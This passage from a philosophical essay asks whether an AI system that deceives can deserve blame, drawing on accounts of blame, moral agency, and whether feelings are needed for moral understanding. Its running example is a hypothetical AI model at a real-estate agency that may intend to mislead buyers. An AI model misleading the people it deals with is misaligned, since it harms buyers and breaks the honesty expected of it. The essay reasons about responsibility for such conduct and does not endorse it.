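People's willingness to blame a robot does not show that it deserves blame. Stuart and Kneer describe several philosophical accounts of blame. It may be a judgement that the wrongdoer showed ill will, or a feeling such as resentment. Miranda Fricker thinks the main purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. An agent could intend to cause a false belief without being capable of ill will or remorse.

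Young children can intend to deceive without being fully responsible for it. A four-year-old who hides a broken cup may well intend her parents to think nothing has happened. Her parents will correct her, but they won't blame her as they would an adult, because she does not yet fully understand why people need to trust one another. Levy has argued that someone who has a moral code but doesn't understand what it means to cause another person distress is not a full moral agent.

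The AI assistant at Dana's agency could be in a similar position. Experiments might show that it intends to mislead buyers. To deserve blame, it would also have to understand why misleading them matters and be able to act on that understanding. A fluent explanation of why deceit is wrong would be weak evidence of this, because its training text contains many such explanations. It would be stronger evidence if the buyer's interests affected what the assistant did in unfamiliar situations, even when nobody had mentioned honesty.

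Philosophers disagree about whether a system would also need feelings to be morally responsible. King and Carruthers think responsibility depends on awareness, meaning what information is available to the agent, and has little to do with what an experience feels like. If so, a system with no feelings could in principle be to blame. Shepherd and Levy leave open the possibility that feelings matter, because some philosophers think people learn what is wrong partly through felt experience. In an example from Preston Werner, two people see youths pouring petrol on a cat. One of them lacks normal empathy, and Werner argues that only the other *sees* the act as bad. If moral understanding depends on such experiences, a system without them might know that deception breaks a rule but not grasp what is bad about it.

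*Pushing the Margins of Responsibility* (2018), an article about Parks, recognises a category of moral disapproval without responsibility, which covers bad actions by small children, animals and machines. This category suits the assistant until there is better evidence that it understands what it does to buyers. A buyer can object to being misled, and the developer can retrain the model, without supposing that the model deserves to suffer. They should blame anyone who knew what the assistant was doing or should have checked, whether or not a court would attribute its aim to the agency.
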